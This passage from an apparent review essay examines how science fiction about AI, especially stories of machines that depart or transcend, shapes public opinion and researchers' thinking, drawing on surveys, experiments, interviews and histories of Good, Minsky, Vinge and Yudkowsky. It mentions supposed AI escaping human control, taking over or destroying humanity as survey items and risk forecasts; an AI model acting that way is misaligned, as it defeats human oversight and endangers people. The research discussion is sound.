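| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |

None of the 71 statements describes an AI that leaves, and Brauner and colleagues did not ask about films. The statement about explaining decisions comes closest to a hidden-machine story, and the public was evenly balanced on it. But an AI might fail to explain its decisions because its developers never built that feature, which is very different from having thoughts that no human could follow.

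The public leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control and away from expecting it to destroy humanity. Presumably, some respondents expect an uncontrolled AI that leaves humanity alive. They might be picturing a machine that departs, one that quietly runs the economy, or unreliable software that nobody can switch off, but they could not specify which in the survey.

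## What experiments find when people watch or read about fictional AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within the March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 Americans what came to mind about AI. Before giving their opinions, all participants received a short definition of AI and were randomly assigned to different texts and pictures. Some read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could "spell the end of humanity", some read both claims, and some read neither. The pictures showed an Amazon Echo speaker with Apple's Siri logo, two mildly humanlike personal robots, or two film villains (a Terminator with the logo of Skynet, the system that commands it, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series). Some participants saw no pictures.

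### Pictures and labels

The pictures alone had no detectable effect on support for AI, and the texts had a small one. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 among people who read about progress, 2.41 among people who read about danger, and 2.50 among people who read no text. Bingaman and colleagues report the gap between the two reading groups as 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average). Neither reading group differed detectably from the people who read no text.

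The pictures did matter a little in combination with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about progress and saw the Echo and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read about danger and saw Skynet and Ultron. That half-point gap is easy to overinterpret, because the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each would usually differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone. The pattern as a whole is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = .01).

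Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed a text to know what to conclude from the pictures. Brewer and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for why the link between science fiction and people's opinions depended on which news they followed.

However, this experiment used a still picture, so it tests whether a reminder of a film changes opinion and provides little evidence about the effect of watching one. Someone who glances at the Skynet logo has no plot to get absorbed in. The respondents also answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the differences lasted even an hour.

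Young and Carpenter's 2018 study, which they summarized for the political science site Good Authority, also tested the effect of reminding people of science fiction. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They randomly varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots" and whether people were asked which science fiction films and shows they had seen before or after being asked their opinion of the weapons. Neither change affected average opinion. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had likewise found that using the actual name of a campaign for a ban, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, did not change support for it.

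The study did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this correlation has the same possible explanations as those in the surveys. Among the keenest fans, opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first. This result is closer to experimental evidence, because the study randomized the question order. But the keenest fans are a small part of the sample, and a sample with no overall effect will often contain some subgroup that seems to show one.

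Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves, noting that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Their randomized results support only the narrower conclusion that a reminder of killer-robot films doesn't change most people's opinions. Nearly everyone in the sample had presumably known about the Terminator for years. If the films had already shaped their opinions, the experiment would find no effect from one more mention.

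That problem is smaller for departure stories. Most people don't know a famous story about a machine that departs, so a reminder would be useless, but watching such a film might give them a new idea.

### A whole film, and a second test two weeks later

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films from 2012. The final sample was 56 students with an average age of 21. Of these, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction film about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the films about equally absorbing, with average ratings of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, so any later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from one film being more gripping.

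The students who watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea afterwards of what a robot carer is and does, a difference of one point on a five-point scale. The difference was still 0.97 points when they answered the same questions online an average of 16 days later. This is by far the largest effect in any of the experiments on fictional AI, and the only one that researchers measured again after a delay.

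It is also the most predictable effect. Students had to say whether they could name chores that a robot might do for elderly people, and half of them had just watched an 89-minute film in which a robot does such chores. Still, a film can work as a narrative template only if viewers remember what they saw, and these students did two weeks later.

The film did not make students detectably more willing to use such a robot. Those who watched it scored 0.16 points higher than the other group right afterwards and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, again on a five-point scale. With so few students, the first figure is compatible with an effect anywhere from a third of a point lower to two-thirds of a point higher, so the experiment can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

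Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect route. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying these steps gives an estimated increase of 0.30 points, which is statistically significant. But the experiment randomized only which film students saw, so the later steps are correlations. The last two measures also overlap a good deal, since a student who agrees that robot care fits their principles has more or less said they would consider it. Appel and colleagues also mention that a clearer idea of a technology might put some people off, which would explain why the overall effect was so small.

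In an experiment by Mara and Appel, people read either a short story or an informational leaflet about a robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, apparently because they saw it as more human.

Fiction can change what people believe about the world as well as how they feel about a product. Appel and colleagues cite several studies in which people read a story and then took a quiz about real life. The readers used information from the story in their answers even when it was wrong. Rapp and colleagues found that readers also did this with stories set in fantastic worlds, but less often than with stories set in everyday ones. Perhaps people store what they learn from a strange setting separately. If so, a viewer of *Her* would more readily believe that lonely people will fall in love with software, which happens in a recognizable city, than that software can run without matter.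 But the quiz questions had known answers, and beliefs about the future of AI may not work the same way.

### Warnings that people read as fact

No published experiment appears to have shown people a film about an AI takeover and then asked what they expect of real AI. Recent experiments on AI risk have used nonfiction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. The most vivid came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a forecast of the near future.

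*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group except the control group, which read nothing, read five headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were about either AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

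Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That increase was only about half as large a share of the scale as the increases on the five-point scale, and it was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

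It is also hard to tell which belief changed, because people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A higher rating could mean that someone now expected a catastrophe, or only that they could now see how one might happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

The experiments tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than to threaten humanity's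 survival, whatever they had read.

Vicsek and Pinter cite critics who make the same complaint about fiction, that stories about AI turning on humanity distract from present-day risks. The headline experiments make this less plausible, but only by analogy, because participants read the warnings as news rather than fiction. Hoes blurred that distinction when she announced the results on social media and called the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom". A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, accepted her finding but called the label "totally inappropriate".

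Telling people that powerful AI will arrive soon also has only a small effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that AI would transform work, with dates from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates were slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets did not change significantly.

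Direct argument may change beliefs somewhat more than fiction does. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments from a moderator and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people who completed surveys before and after it. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

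This was not an experiment and had no control group. The audience had chosen to come, and the moderator and the speaker reported the results themselves. These conditions would all tend to exaggerate the effect, yet the average rose by only about six percentage points. A much larger change from a single film would be surprising, unless stories persuade people far better than arguments do.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organizations, doubt that extinction is a good subject for winning the public's attention, partly because people can't relate it to their own lives. In their message tests, concern about AI rose when the subject was more personal, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships or mental health. If this applies to films, *Her* would worry people more through Theodore's heartbreak than through the disappearance of all the AI operating systems.

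### How much stories change opinions on other subjects

Two experiments on science funding and satellites show how much effect a short story can be expected to have. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. In the first experiment, with 1,007 adults, some people spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training. In the second, with 894, they wrote about living through a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same subject. The rest used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

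The table gives the differences between these groups in standard deviations. Ashkinaze and colleagues report the first two columns of figures. Subtracting the first column from the second gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert's story alone.

| What changed | Own story compared with expert's story | Own story compared with irrelevant writing | Expert's story compared with irrelevant writing |
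|---|---|---|---|
| How close science funding felt | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| How close satellite attacks felt | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The last column is the most relevant to films and novels, because their audiences don't usually write themselves into the story. Reading a fixed story made the subject feel closer to people's own lives by about half a standard deviation and hardly changed what they wanted done, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, *Robot and Frank* clearly affected how students pictured the robot but had no detectable effect on whether they would use it.

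Stories had more effect on people who knew less. Among participants who said they were unfamiliar with science funding, writing their own story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than reading the expert's, but among the rest it made no difference whether they wrote or read. The Harvard talk had a similar pattern, with an average increase of 12 points for the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk and a decrease of 4 points for the 10 who called themselves experts. If familiarity with a plot works like familiarity with an issue, an unusual story about AI leaving could have more effect than another one about a killer robot.

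Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured how absorbed people were, which researchers call transportation. Writing one's own story seemed to affect opinions mainly by making the subject feel personally relevant, and absorption added little. They did not randomize either feeling, so this is only suggestive, but it would count against transcendence stories having much influence. Viewers may be absorbed in *Her* or *2001*, but they are unlikely to feel that a mind leaving the physical universe is relevant to their own lives.

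### Awe

Stories about transcendence may have an emotional effect that stories about patients and satellites lack. Clarke's Star-Child and Asimov's last computer seem designed to produce awe, which people feel when they encounter something vast and new to them. *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* (Dolan, 2025) describes three studies of science fiction and awe that Fuzhong Wu and Zheng Zhang conducted in China.

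In the first, 1,060 adults each recalled how films of one genre, randomly assigned from 12, had made them feel. They reported more awe for science fiction than for any other genre, but science fiction did not stand out in the same way for related emotions such as hope, gratitude and compassion. Each genre had only about 90 participants. They were also describing memories of a whole category, so their answers may reflect the genre's reputation as much as any film.

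Wu and Zhang then ran two experiments in which nearly 1,000 people read a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme, or nothing. The stories were about people fleeing an asteroid or a wildfire in one experiment, and about futuristic or present-day cities in the other. In both experiments, people who read the science fiction felt more awe and identified more strongly with humanity as a whole, and statistical analysis suggested that the awe explained the stronger identification.

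The first pair of stories differs in scale as well as genre. An asteroid can threaten everyone on Earth, while a wildfire threatens people nearby, so readers of the asteroid story had a separate reason to think about humanity as a whole. The stories about cities are less open to this objection, and they gave the same result.

The third study surveyed 543 students three times over two months. Those who consumed more science fiction went on to feel more awe in daily life, and those who felt more awe went on to identify more with humanity. Influence also seemed to run the other way, since students who already identified with humanity consumed more science fiction the following month. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the students what to read or watch.

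Wu and Zhang studied solidarity, using stories about disasters and cities, so any link between awe and beliefs about AI risk is guesswork. Awe at a superintelligence might make it seem admirable and therefore safe. It might also have the opposite effect, because awe in these experiments made people feel closer to one another, much as Theodore and Amy are on the roof at the end of *Her*. Viewers who feel more attached to humanity might become more anxious to protect it from machines, including ones they found beautiful.

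### Why robots are a poor guide to departures

No published experiment appears to have shown people a story that ends with the AI departing. In July 2026, Vicsek and Pinter listed several earlier studies on whether science fiction shapes attitudes to AI or makes people more afraid of it, but said the effects of its darker stories on ordinary people's view of the future were still under-researched.

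The results for robots may not apply to transcendent superintelligence, because some of them seem to depend on the robot having a body. Students understood the machine in *Robot and Frank* better because they had watched it work. Jonze's *Her* doesn't show where Samantha goes, so its viewers might get a clearer idea of companion software but no idea of transcendence. Mara and Appel's readers found a robot less eerie because it seemed more human, and it's hard to see how that would apply to a mind that no longer has any form.

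An AI that leaves is also harder to judge as good or bad than an armed robot. Even pictures of Skynet and Ultron, who are plainly villains, affected opinion only when paired with a text. The ending of *Her* is far more ambiguous, as its critics' disagreements suggest, so its effect might depend even more on the review a person reads afterwards or the friend they saw it with.

Feelings about one kind of AI don't necessarily spread to others. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues describe an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had hardly used a chatbot. Some had a short conversation with one, and the others did not. The conversation changed how people felt about chatbots but not about AI in general. If talking to a real AI has such a limited effect, affection for a fictional operating system may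 not change what people think of the systems companies are building.

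## What people say in interviews and focus groups

None of the surveys or experiments described so far offered an AI that leaves as a possible answer, but people can bring one up themselves in an interview. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, although they were not looking for mentions of AI leaving. They chose students aged 19 to 23 from outside science and engineering and excluded anyone working in IT, to hear from people without expert knowledge. They held half of the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024–25.

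The interviewers asked students what they expected and had them imagine a good future and a bad one. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

### Films that reach people who have not seen them

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected by fiction may still draw on it. That is plausible, although people can mention a film without being influenced by it. They might, for example, cite *The Terminator* to illustrate what will not happen.

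Some students knew the plots secondhand. One had never seen *The Terminator* but said that "even I am influenced by it", and another had heard about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes online. Both would score low on a survey measure of how much science fiction people watch, so such surveys may miss some of the influence of the best-known plots. A departure plot would reach people who avoid the genre only if it spread in the same way, and none of the remarks that Vicsek and Pinter quote suggests that one does.

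Six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most thought, as one put it, that the films have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified".

### The imagination gap

Students found it easy to imagine bad futures. One student described everything in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and survivors living in smaller civilizations. He suspected he had taken this from a film whose title he couldn't remember. About a third of the students at some point just named a film and relied on the interviewer to know the rest.

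Most students found good futures much harder to describe than bad ones. They hoped for better health care or safer countries but gave few details, and their specific examples were often of present-day life with better appliances, such as robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap": people can imagine and describe bad futures with AI in more detail than good ones because the stories around them are mostly dystopian. In Bory and colleagues' terms, the students had strong narratives about dystopias but weak ones about utopias.

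More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some of those who said the good future was easier explained that they wanted it to happen. Vicsek and Pinter compared these answers with how vividly each student had described the two futures, and suspect that some of the students who chose the good future had not found it easier.

The gap seems real, but interviews can't show that films caused it. Bad futures may be easier to turn into stories, and one student said they have more potential for drama. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's social effects, offers some historical evidence against this explanation. It notes that utopias were once more popular than dystopias, which became really popular only around the middle of the 20th century. If so, writers did not always find good futures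 so unrewarding, though they had a whole book to develop one and the students had only a few minutes.

Researchers also disagree about which stories are missing. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) report in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* that scholars who study the future of AI saw a lack of stories about the everyday realities of the technology, and one of them spoke of a "story crisis". Vicsek and Pinter would rather have ambitious stories about good societies. They recommend backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

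### *Her* as a hopeful film

Vicsek and Pinter found only a few explicit references to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her* as sources of hope. The reference to *Her* is the only sign of a departure story in the study. It suggests that the film can give people hopeful pictures of AI, even though it ends with Theodore losing Samantha.

Students who mentioned *Her* may not have had the AIs' departure in mind. Vicsek and Pinter say that students sometimes drew on the pleasant part of a film, before the trouble starts. In *Her*, that would be the part where Samantha sorts Theodore's email and cheers him up. *Elysium* is an odd choice for a hopeful film, since the rich have left a ruined Earth for a comfortable space station with machines that cure any disease. A student who finds it hopeful is presumably thinking of the machines.

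The love story could also count as a bad future. One student, talking about films in general, said that an emotional bond between a person and an AI "becomes a complication" and that she couldn't imagine feeling one herself.

Vicsek and Pinter list uprising, machine dictatorship, people becoming unnecessary, and alienation as the themes of the bad futures. They don't list AI leaving, but the questions made that answer unlikely. At least one interviewer asked for a very negative future "to which robots and artificial intelligence contribute". An AI that has left no longer contributes anything, good or bad, and the word "robots" encourages people to think of machines with bodies. Asking what the most advanced AI might eventually do would have been a fairer test.

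Some people come closer to transcendence when they choose their own comparisons for AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of metaphors collected from the public, groups some of them under the label "unexplored realm". One person compared AI to outer space "because there's so much we don't know about it", another to a black hole, and another to the Milky Way, with its "wonder and beauty". These people find AI vast and mysterious, as characters in hidden-machine stories do. But outer space is unknown mainly because people have explored so little of it, so the comparison doesn't imply that AI is beyond human understanding.

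### A century or two away

Students who thought the most dramatic outcomes were possible at all usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. The interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have pushed the dates back, because a student who wanted to say "not soon" had to pick a later date. Still, the students' dates are much later than Christiano's, who warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

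Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing and think it matters politically. They cite research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem far away. A student who expects machines to take over in the 22nd century can take the idea seriously without seeing any reason to regulate AI companies now.

A few students thought the films portrayed AI too negatively and became more positive about it in reaction, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. This is based on the students' own accounts, so it is weak evidence that the films caused the change. If the effect is real, it could help explain why surveys find little connection between watching science fiction and supporting AI. A film that frightens some viewers and makes others more optimistic could affect both groups without changing the average. The ending of *Her* is less likely to provoke such a reaction,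 because the film doesn't present AI as an enemy.

### After ChatGPT

In the first wave, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several knew only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. Students often drew most of what they said about AI's future from films. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness, and were more likely to say they relied less on science fiction. They had also mostly stopped assuming that AI could not make art.

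After using chatbots, some students thought the films might have a point because a chatbot could already talk so fluently, while others thought the experience showed that the films exaggerated. The comparison between the two waves is rough because Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time and don't give separate counts for each wave, and because news coverage of AI had grown along with its use.

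Personal experience may replace fiction as the source of people's ideas only for the kinds of AI they can try. A student who uses ChatGPT every day learns what a chatbot gets wrong, but has no experience with an AI far more intelligent than any person. Films could therefore remain students' main source of ideas about superintelligence even as they lose influence over what students think of next year's products.

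### Film clips in Texas

Nader and colleagues held focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin to help write their 2020 survey. They recruited film students, computer science students and staff, and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Her* and other works. Because the researchers chose the clips, these discussions can't show which works people would have thought of on their own.

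Only one participant described a doomsday scenario as realistic. The participant expected an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" to turn the world to ash by accident while optimizing some product. This scenario is close to the usual argument for AI risk and has little in common with *The Terminator*. Other participants worried more about bias, privacy and surveillance, and one said that if there were a doomsday, a person would cause it using AI.

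No one in the groups believed that a person could have an emotional connection with an AI like the one in *Her*, although a few were interested in the prospect. In the survey that followed, about one in five respondents said they could feel affection for an AI or have an emotional relationship with one. The questions were not identical, and saying this in front of classmates or colleagues may be more embarrassing than ticking a box. But a few conversations can also easily miss a fairly common opinion. Nader and colleagues don't report how many people took part in the groups.

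They used *Her* to start a conversation about AI as a romantic or sexual partner, and they report no discussion of its ending.

### Fiction as shorthand

*Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) is the most detailed study of how people use science fiction in conversation, though it is not about AI. It describes 20 focus groups in England and Wales, in which 133 people discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology. The participants ranged from teenagers to people over 65, a much wider age range than in Budapest.

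Focus group participants named more than 40 books and films in total. About half of the groups mentioned Frankenstein, mostly as shorthand for scientists who tamper with nature or go too far. Only one group clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and assumed, from films, that a human clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts.

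Most of the others knew that the stories were invented, and they justified their worries by citing real events such as the thalidomide scandal. According to *Media Discourses and Framing of Risk* (Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock, 2008), a longer report on the same project, participants cited the Iraq war as a reason for concern more often than *1984*, *Brave New World* or Frankenstein.

Many participants knew nanotechnology only from *Star Trek* and similar stories, and it worried them least. GM crops worried them most, though they could hardly name any fiction about them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fiction were the main source of public fear. Three technologies are too few to prove much, and these differ in other ways, since people eat GM food and many distrusted the companies behind it. But the comparison does show that a technology can alarm people without much influence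 from fiction. When Vicsek and Pinter began their interviews, AI was more like nanotechnology, because many students knew it mainly from films.

The British participants also took fictional hopes more seriously than fictional fears. They laughed at swarms of tiny robots getting out of control, but pointed out that *Star Trek* had shown flip phones long before anyone owned one. That argument would be hard to make for transcendence, since no existing device is an early version of a mind without matter.

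Participants sometimes took an unexpected message from a film. *The Boys from Brazil*, in which a scientist tries to recreate Hitler by cloning, seems designed to frighten viewers, but two people who had seen it found it reassuring because it suggested that upbringing matters more than genes. Critics also disagree sharply about *Her*.

Hughes and Kitzinger are cautious about people's accounts of what influences them. Most participants said that frightening films did not affect them but readily believed that such films affected children or less sophisticated viewers. People may say this partly to present themselves as sensible. Similarly, students in the Budapest interviews who admitted being influenced may have wanted to seem self-aware. It is therefore safer to rely on how people used films in conversation than on their own estimates of the effect.

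### Blaming fiction for public fears

Scientists and policy makers told Hughes and colleagues that science fiction was adding to public fear and resistance to new technology. Kitzinger later argued, in a 2010 article summarized by Pintér, that this complaint serves as an alibi, because blaming films for people's fears about a technology lets scientists dismiss those fears without discussing them. The complaint also implies that only scientists have a valid picture of the future. On this view, it is acceptable for films to inspire engineers, even though they supposedly mislead the public.

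This explains why some people might find it convenient to blame fiction, but to show that they are wrong, Kitzinger needs evidence about audiences. Her focus groups provide good evidence about GM crops, since people's objections had so little to do with stories. The case is weaker for AI, because most of the Budapest students drew on a film when they imagined something going wrong.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble science fiction. One man in the British groups said his own worry sounded stupid because "it sounds like a film". Someone worried that developers can no longer follow an AI's reasoning might have the same trouble, since that idea sounds like a story about a hidden machine. Specialists' warnings can be dismissed in the same way. The two speakers in *Why They Disagree* who trace fear of a takeover to a century of robot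 fiction make this kind of argument, although some of the people who warn of a takeover build AI systems themselves.

Hughes and colleagues add that people who complain about fictional fears tend to overlook how speculative their own promises are. Focus group participants often believed that stem cell research had already produced cures, and some credited it with face and limb transplants. They got much of this optimism from the news.

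## Records of influence on AI researchers, company leaders and officials

Scientists who blame films for the public's fears often grew up on the same films. The computer scientist Hector Levesque once defined AI as the study of making computers behave as they do in the movies. In *artificial intelligence and science fiction*, a mailing-list exchange among humanities scholars, Baker, Royar and Schaffer (2022) replied to a colleague who had quoted the definition and thought Levesque meant it seriously.

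Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's pilot study, *What AI researchers read* (2022), is the nearest thing to a systematic study of the question. They interviewed 20 practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading and found six areas in which literature plays a part. It can affect whether researchers enter the field and what they work on. It gives them something in common with colleagues and a way to explain their work to outsiders. They also use it to think about ethics and to imagine the societies their work might lead to.

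Dillon (2022) gives examples in a separate article. A researcher in network technology said that *Neuromancer* had influenced his team's work by making them want a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their ideas. Another researcher went into robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories, hoping to become a real Susan Calvin. A major British AI center has named two common areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she should read them. Others used Banks's Culture novels or Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy as models of a future society. A researcher who works on computers and emotion preferred Agatha Christie.

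These researchers had read stories of transcendence, including *Neuromancer* and the Culture novels. But in Dillon's examples, they took an interface from Gibson and a social order from Banks, and nobody mentions a machine that leaves. One possible exception is the researcher who used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds. Tarkovsky's *Solaris*, based on a Lem novel, is about an alien intelligence that humans fail to understand, but Dillon doesn't name the film.

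Twenty people are too few to represent a profession, and those who agree to talk about their reading probably read more than most. Dillon herself writes that claims of direct influence "are actually very rare" and that many turn out to be apocryphal or less clear-cut than they seem.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) is much more confident about this influence. He says science fiction affects scientists and engineers so strongly that some colleges use it to teach AI, though such courses mainly show that teachers expect students to enjoy it. His better argument is that an appealing story can make one concept standard in a field and crowd out alternatives, whether or not the concept is valid. Researchers could test this by tracing where a concept came from and who adopted it.

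Mentions in researchers' publications are a rough measure of science fiction's influence on them. Pintér describes a study by Mubin and colleagues that searched the computing literature for 18 popular science fiction robots and found 121 mentions in 102 articles. The average of barely more than one mention per article suggests passing references, and mentions were more common in philosophical articles than in technical ones. Pintér also summarizes a study in which 128 engineering students answered questions after seeing science fiction films and reading an article about robots. Nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic, but the study did not measure what they thought beforehand, so the films may not have influenced their answers.

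Publications may also understate science fiction's influence, because a researcher who got an idea from a novel might have good reason to cite something else. Pintér cites a survey by Zoccarato and colleagues of 194 employees, many of whom did not consider science fiction a legitimate source of ideas at work.

Records about particular people are more informative when sorted by how much influence the story had. Most contain only a mention of it. In a few, the story is said to have led the person to a career or a subject, and in a handful it seems to have changed a specific decision.

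### Good, Minsky and *2001*

The AI researchers I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and the influence ran mostly from them to the film. Good had published his argument about an intelligence explosion in 1965, three years before the film came out. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Kubrick consulted him about computing and AI. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Arthur C. Clarke used the names of Good and Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, in the novel to explain how HAL could think.

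Accounts of Minsky's role differ. Stork, who made a documentary about HAL, writes that nobody but Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. But Minsky told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that Kubrick wouldn't reveal the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. Elsewhere in the interview, he described drawing the mechanical hands of the ship's pod on the back of an envelope, and said the whole thing took about three days. These accounts connect the advisers with HAL and the hardware, but not with the aliens who turn into pure energy.

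Good was also familiar with science fiction. In the 1965 paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He then remarked that this point was seldom made outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." When Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, he replaced these remarks with an ellipsis.

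Good credits fiction with the point that a superintelligent machine would need to be controlled, which matters only if the machine stays. He doesn't name a story or say he learned the point from one, and his argument for the intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any story.

The clearest case of a story changing what either man did has nothing to do with AI. According to Dillon, one of Clarke's works of fiction inspired Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

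### Vinge's stories and his essay

Vinge taught computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels in the summers. Hafner (2001), in *A Scientist's Art*, reported that Vinge published no technical papers on superhuman machines and put his ideas about them into science fiction. This makes him a good test case for whether fiction can introduce an idea to a technical field, but also makes it hard to tell what influenced him.

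Vinge's fiction on the subject came before his nonfiction. He told Blaschke that his first American sale, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about amplified intelligence and hinted at how radically it might change things. He first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983 he published a short piece in *Omni* magazine, which he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he presented the essay that made the term famous.

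When Blaschke asked whether the concept owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, Vinge said he couldn't tell. He thought people who consider technical progress run into the idea "for the most part independently". Good seems to be an example, since Vinge said he discovered Good's paper for himself. If Vinge was right, the idea would have spread among researchers even without his stories, though perhaps later or under a less memorable name.

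Nine of the 30 numbered sources in Vinge's 1993 essay are works of fiction, two of them his own. He based his forecast of when superhuman intelligence would arrive on the steady improvement of computer hardware, citing a book by Hans Moravec. He used the fiction mostly to illustrate what might follow. Greg Bear's "Blood Music" showed enormous changes happening within hours, and Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* showed why an internet that became intelligent might be a nightmare. Frank Herbert's *Dune* provided an example of a law against thinking machines, though Vinge thought such a law would only ensure that someone else built them first.

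Vinge's essay comes closest to describing transcendence at its end, where he quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote that God is what mind becomes once it has passed beyond our comprehension.

Vinge continued to present fiction alongside forecasts when he spoke to engineers. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge 2005), given at a conference on computer systems, he listed his own novel *A Deepness in the Sky* under a scenario in which hardware stops improving. He introduced the singularity as the scenario he had been "peddling for a long time". In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, he suggested that the singularity might explain why there is no sign of alien civilizations. This hypothesis is close to a departure story, since one theory holds that the aliens have become too weird for us.

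How far Vinge's ideas spread is harder to establish. Noahpinion, in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, finds in his 1983 and 1993 essays basically all the concepts that AI engineers and their critics still argue about, but thinks his fiction made him the father of the singularity. Broderick (2012), in *Terrible Angels*, complains that writers often deny Vinge due credit for reaching these ideas early. A search for acknowledgments would therefore miss some of his influence, while a search for similar ideas would overstate it by including people who reached them independently.

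### Yudkowsky and the Powers

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most explicit statement of influence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message he sent to a mailing list at 18, he described borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library. On page 47, he read that the creation of greater intelligence would bring human history to a kind of singularity, after which "the world will pass beyond our understanding". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

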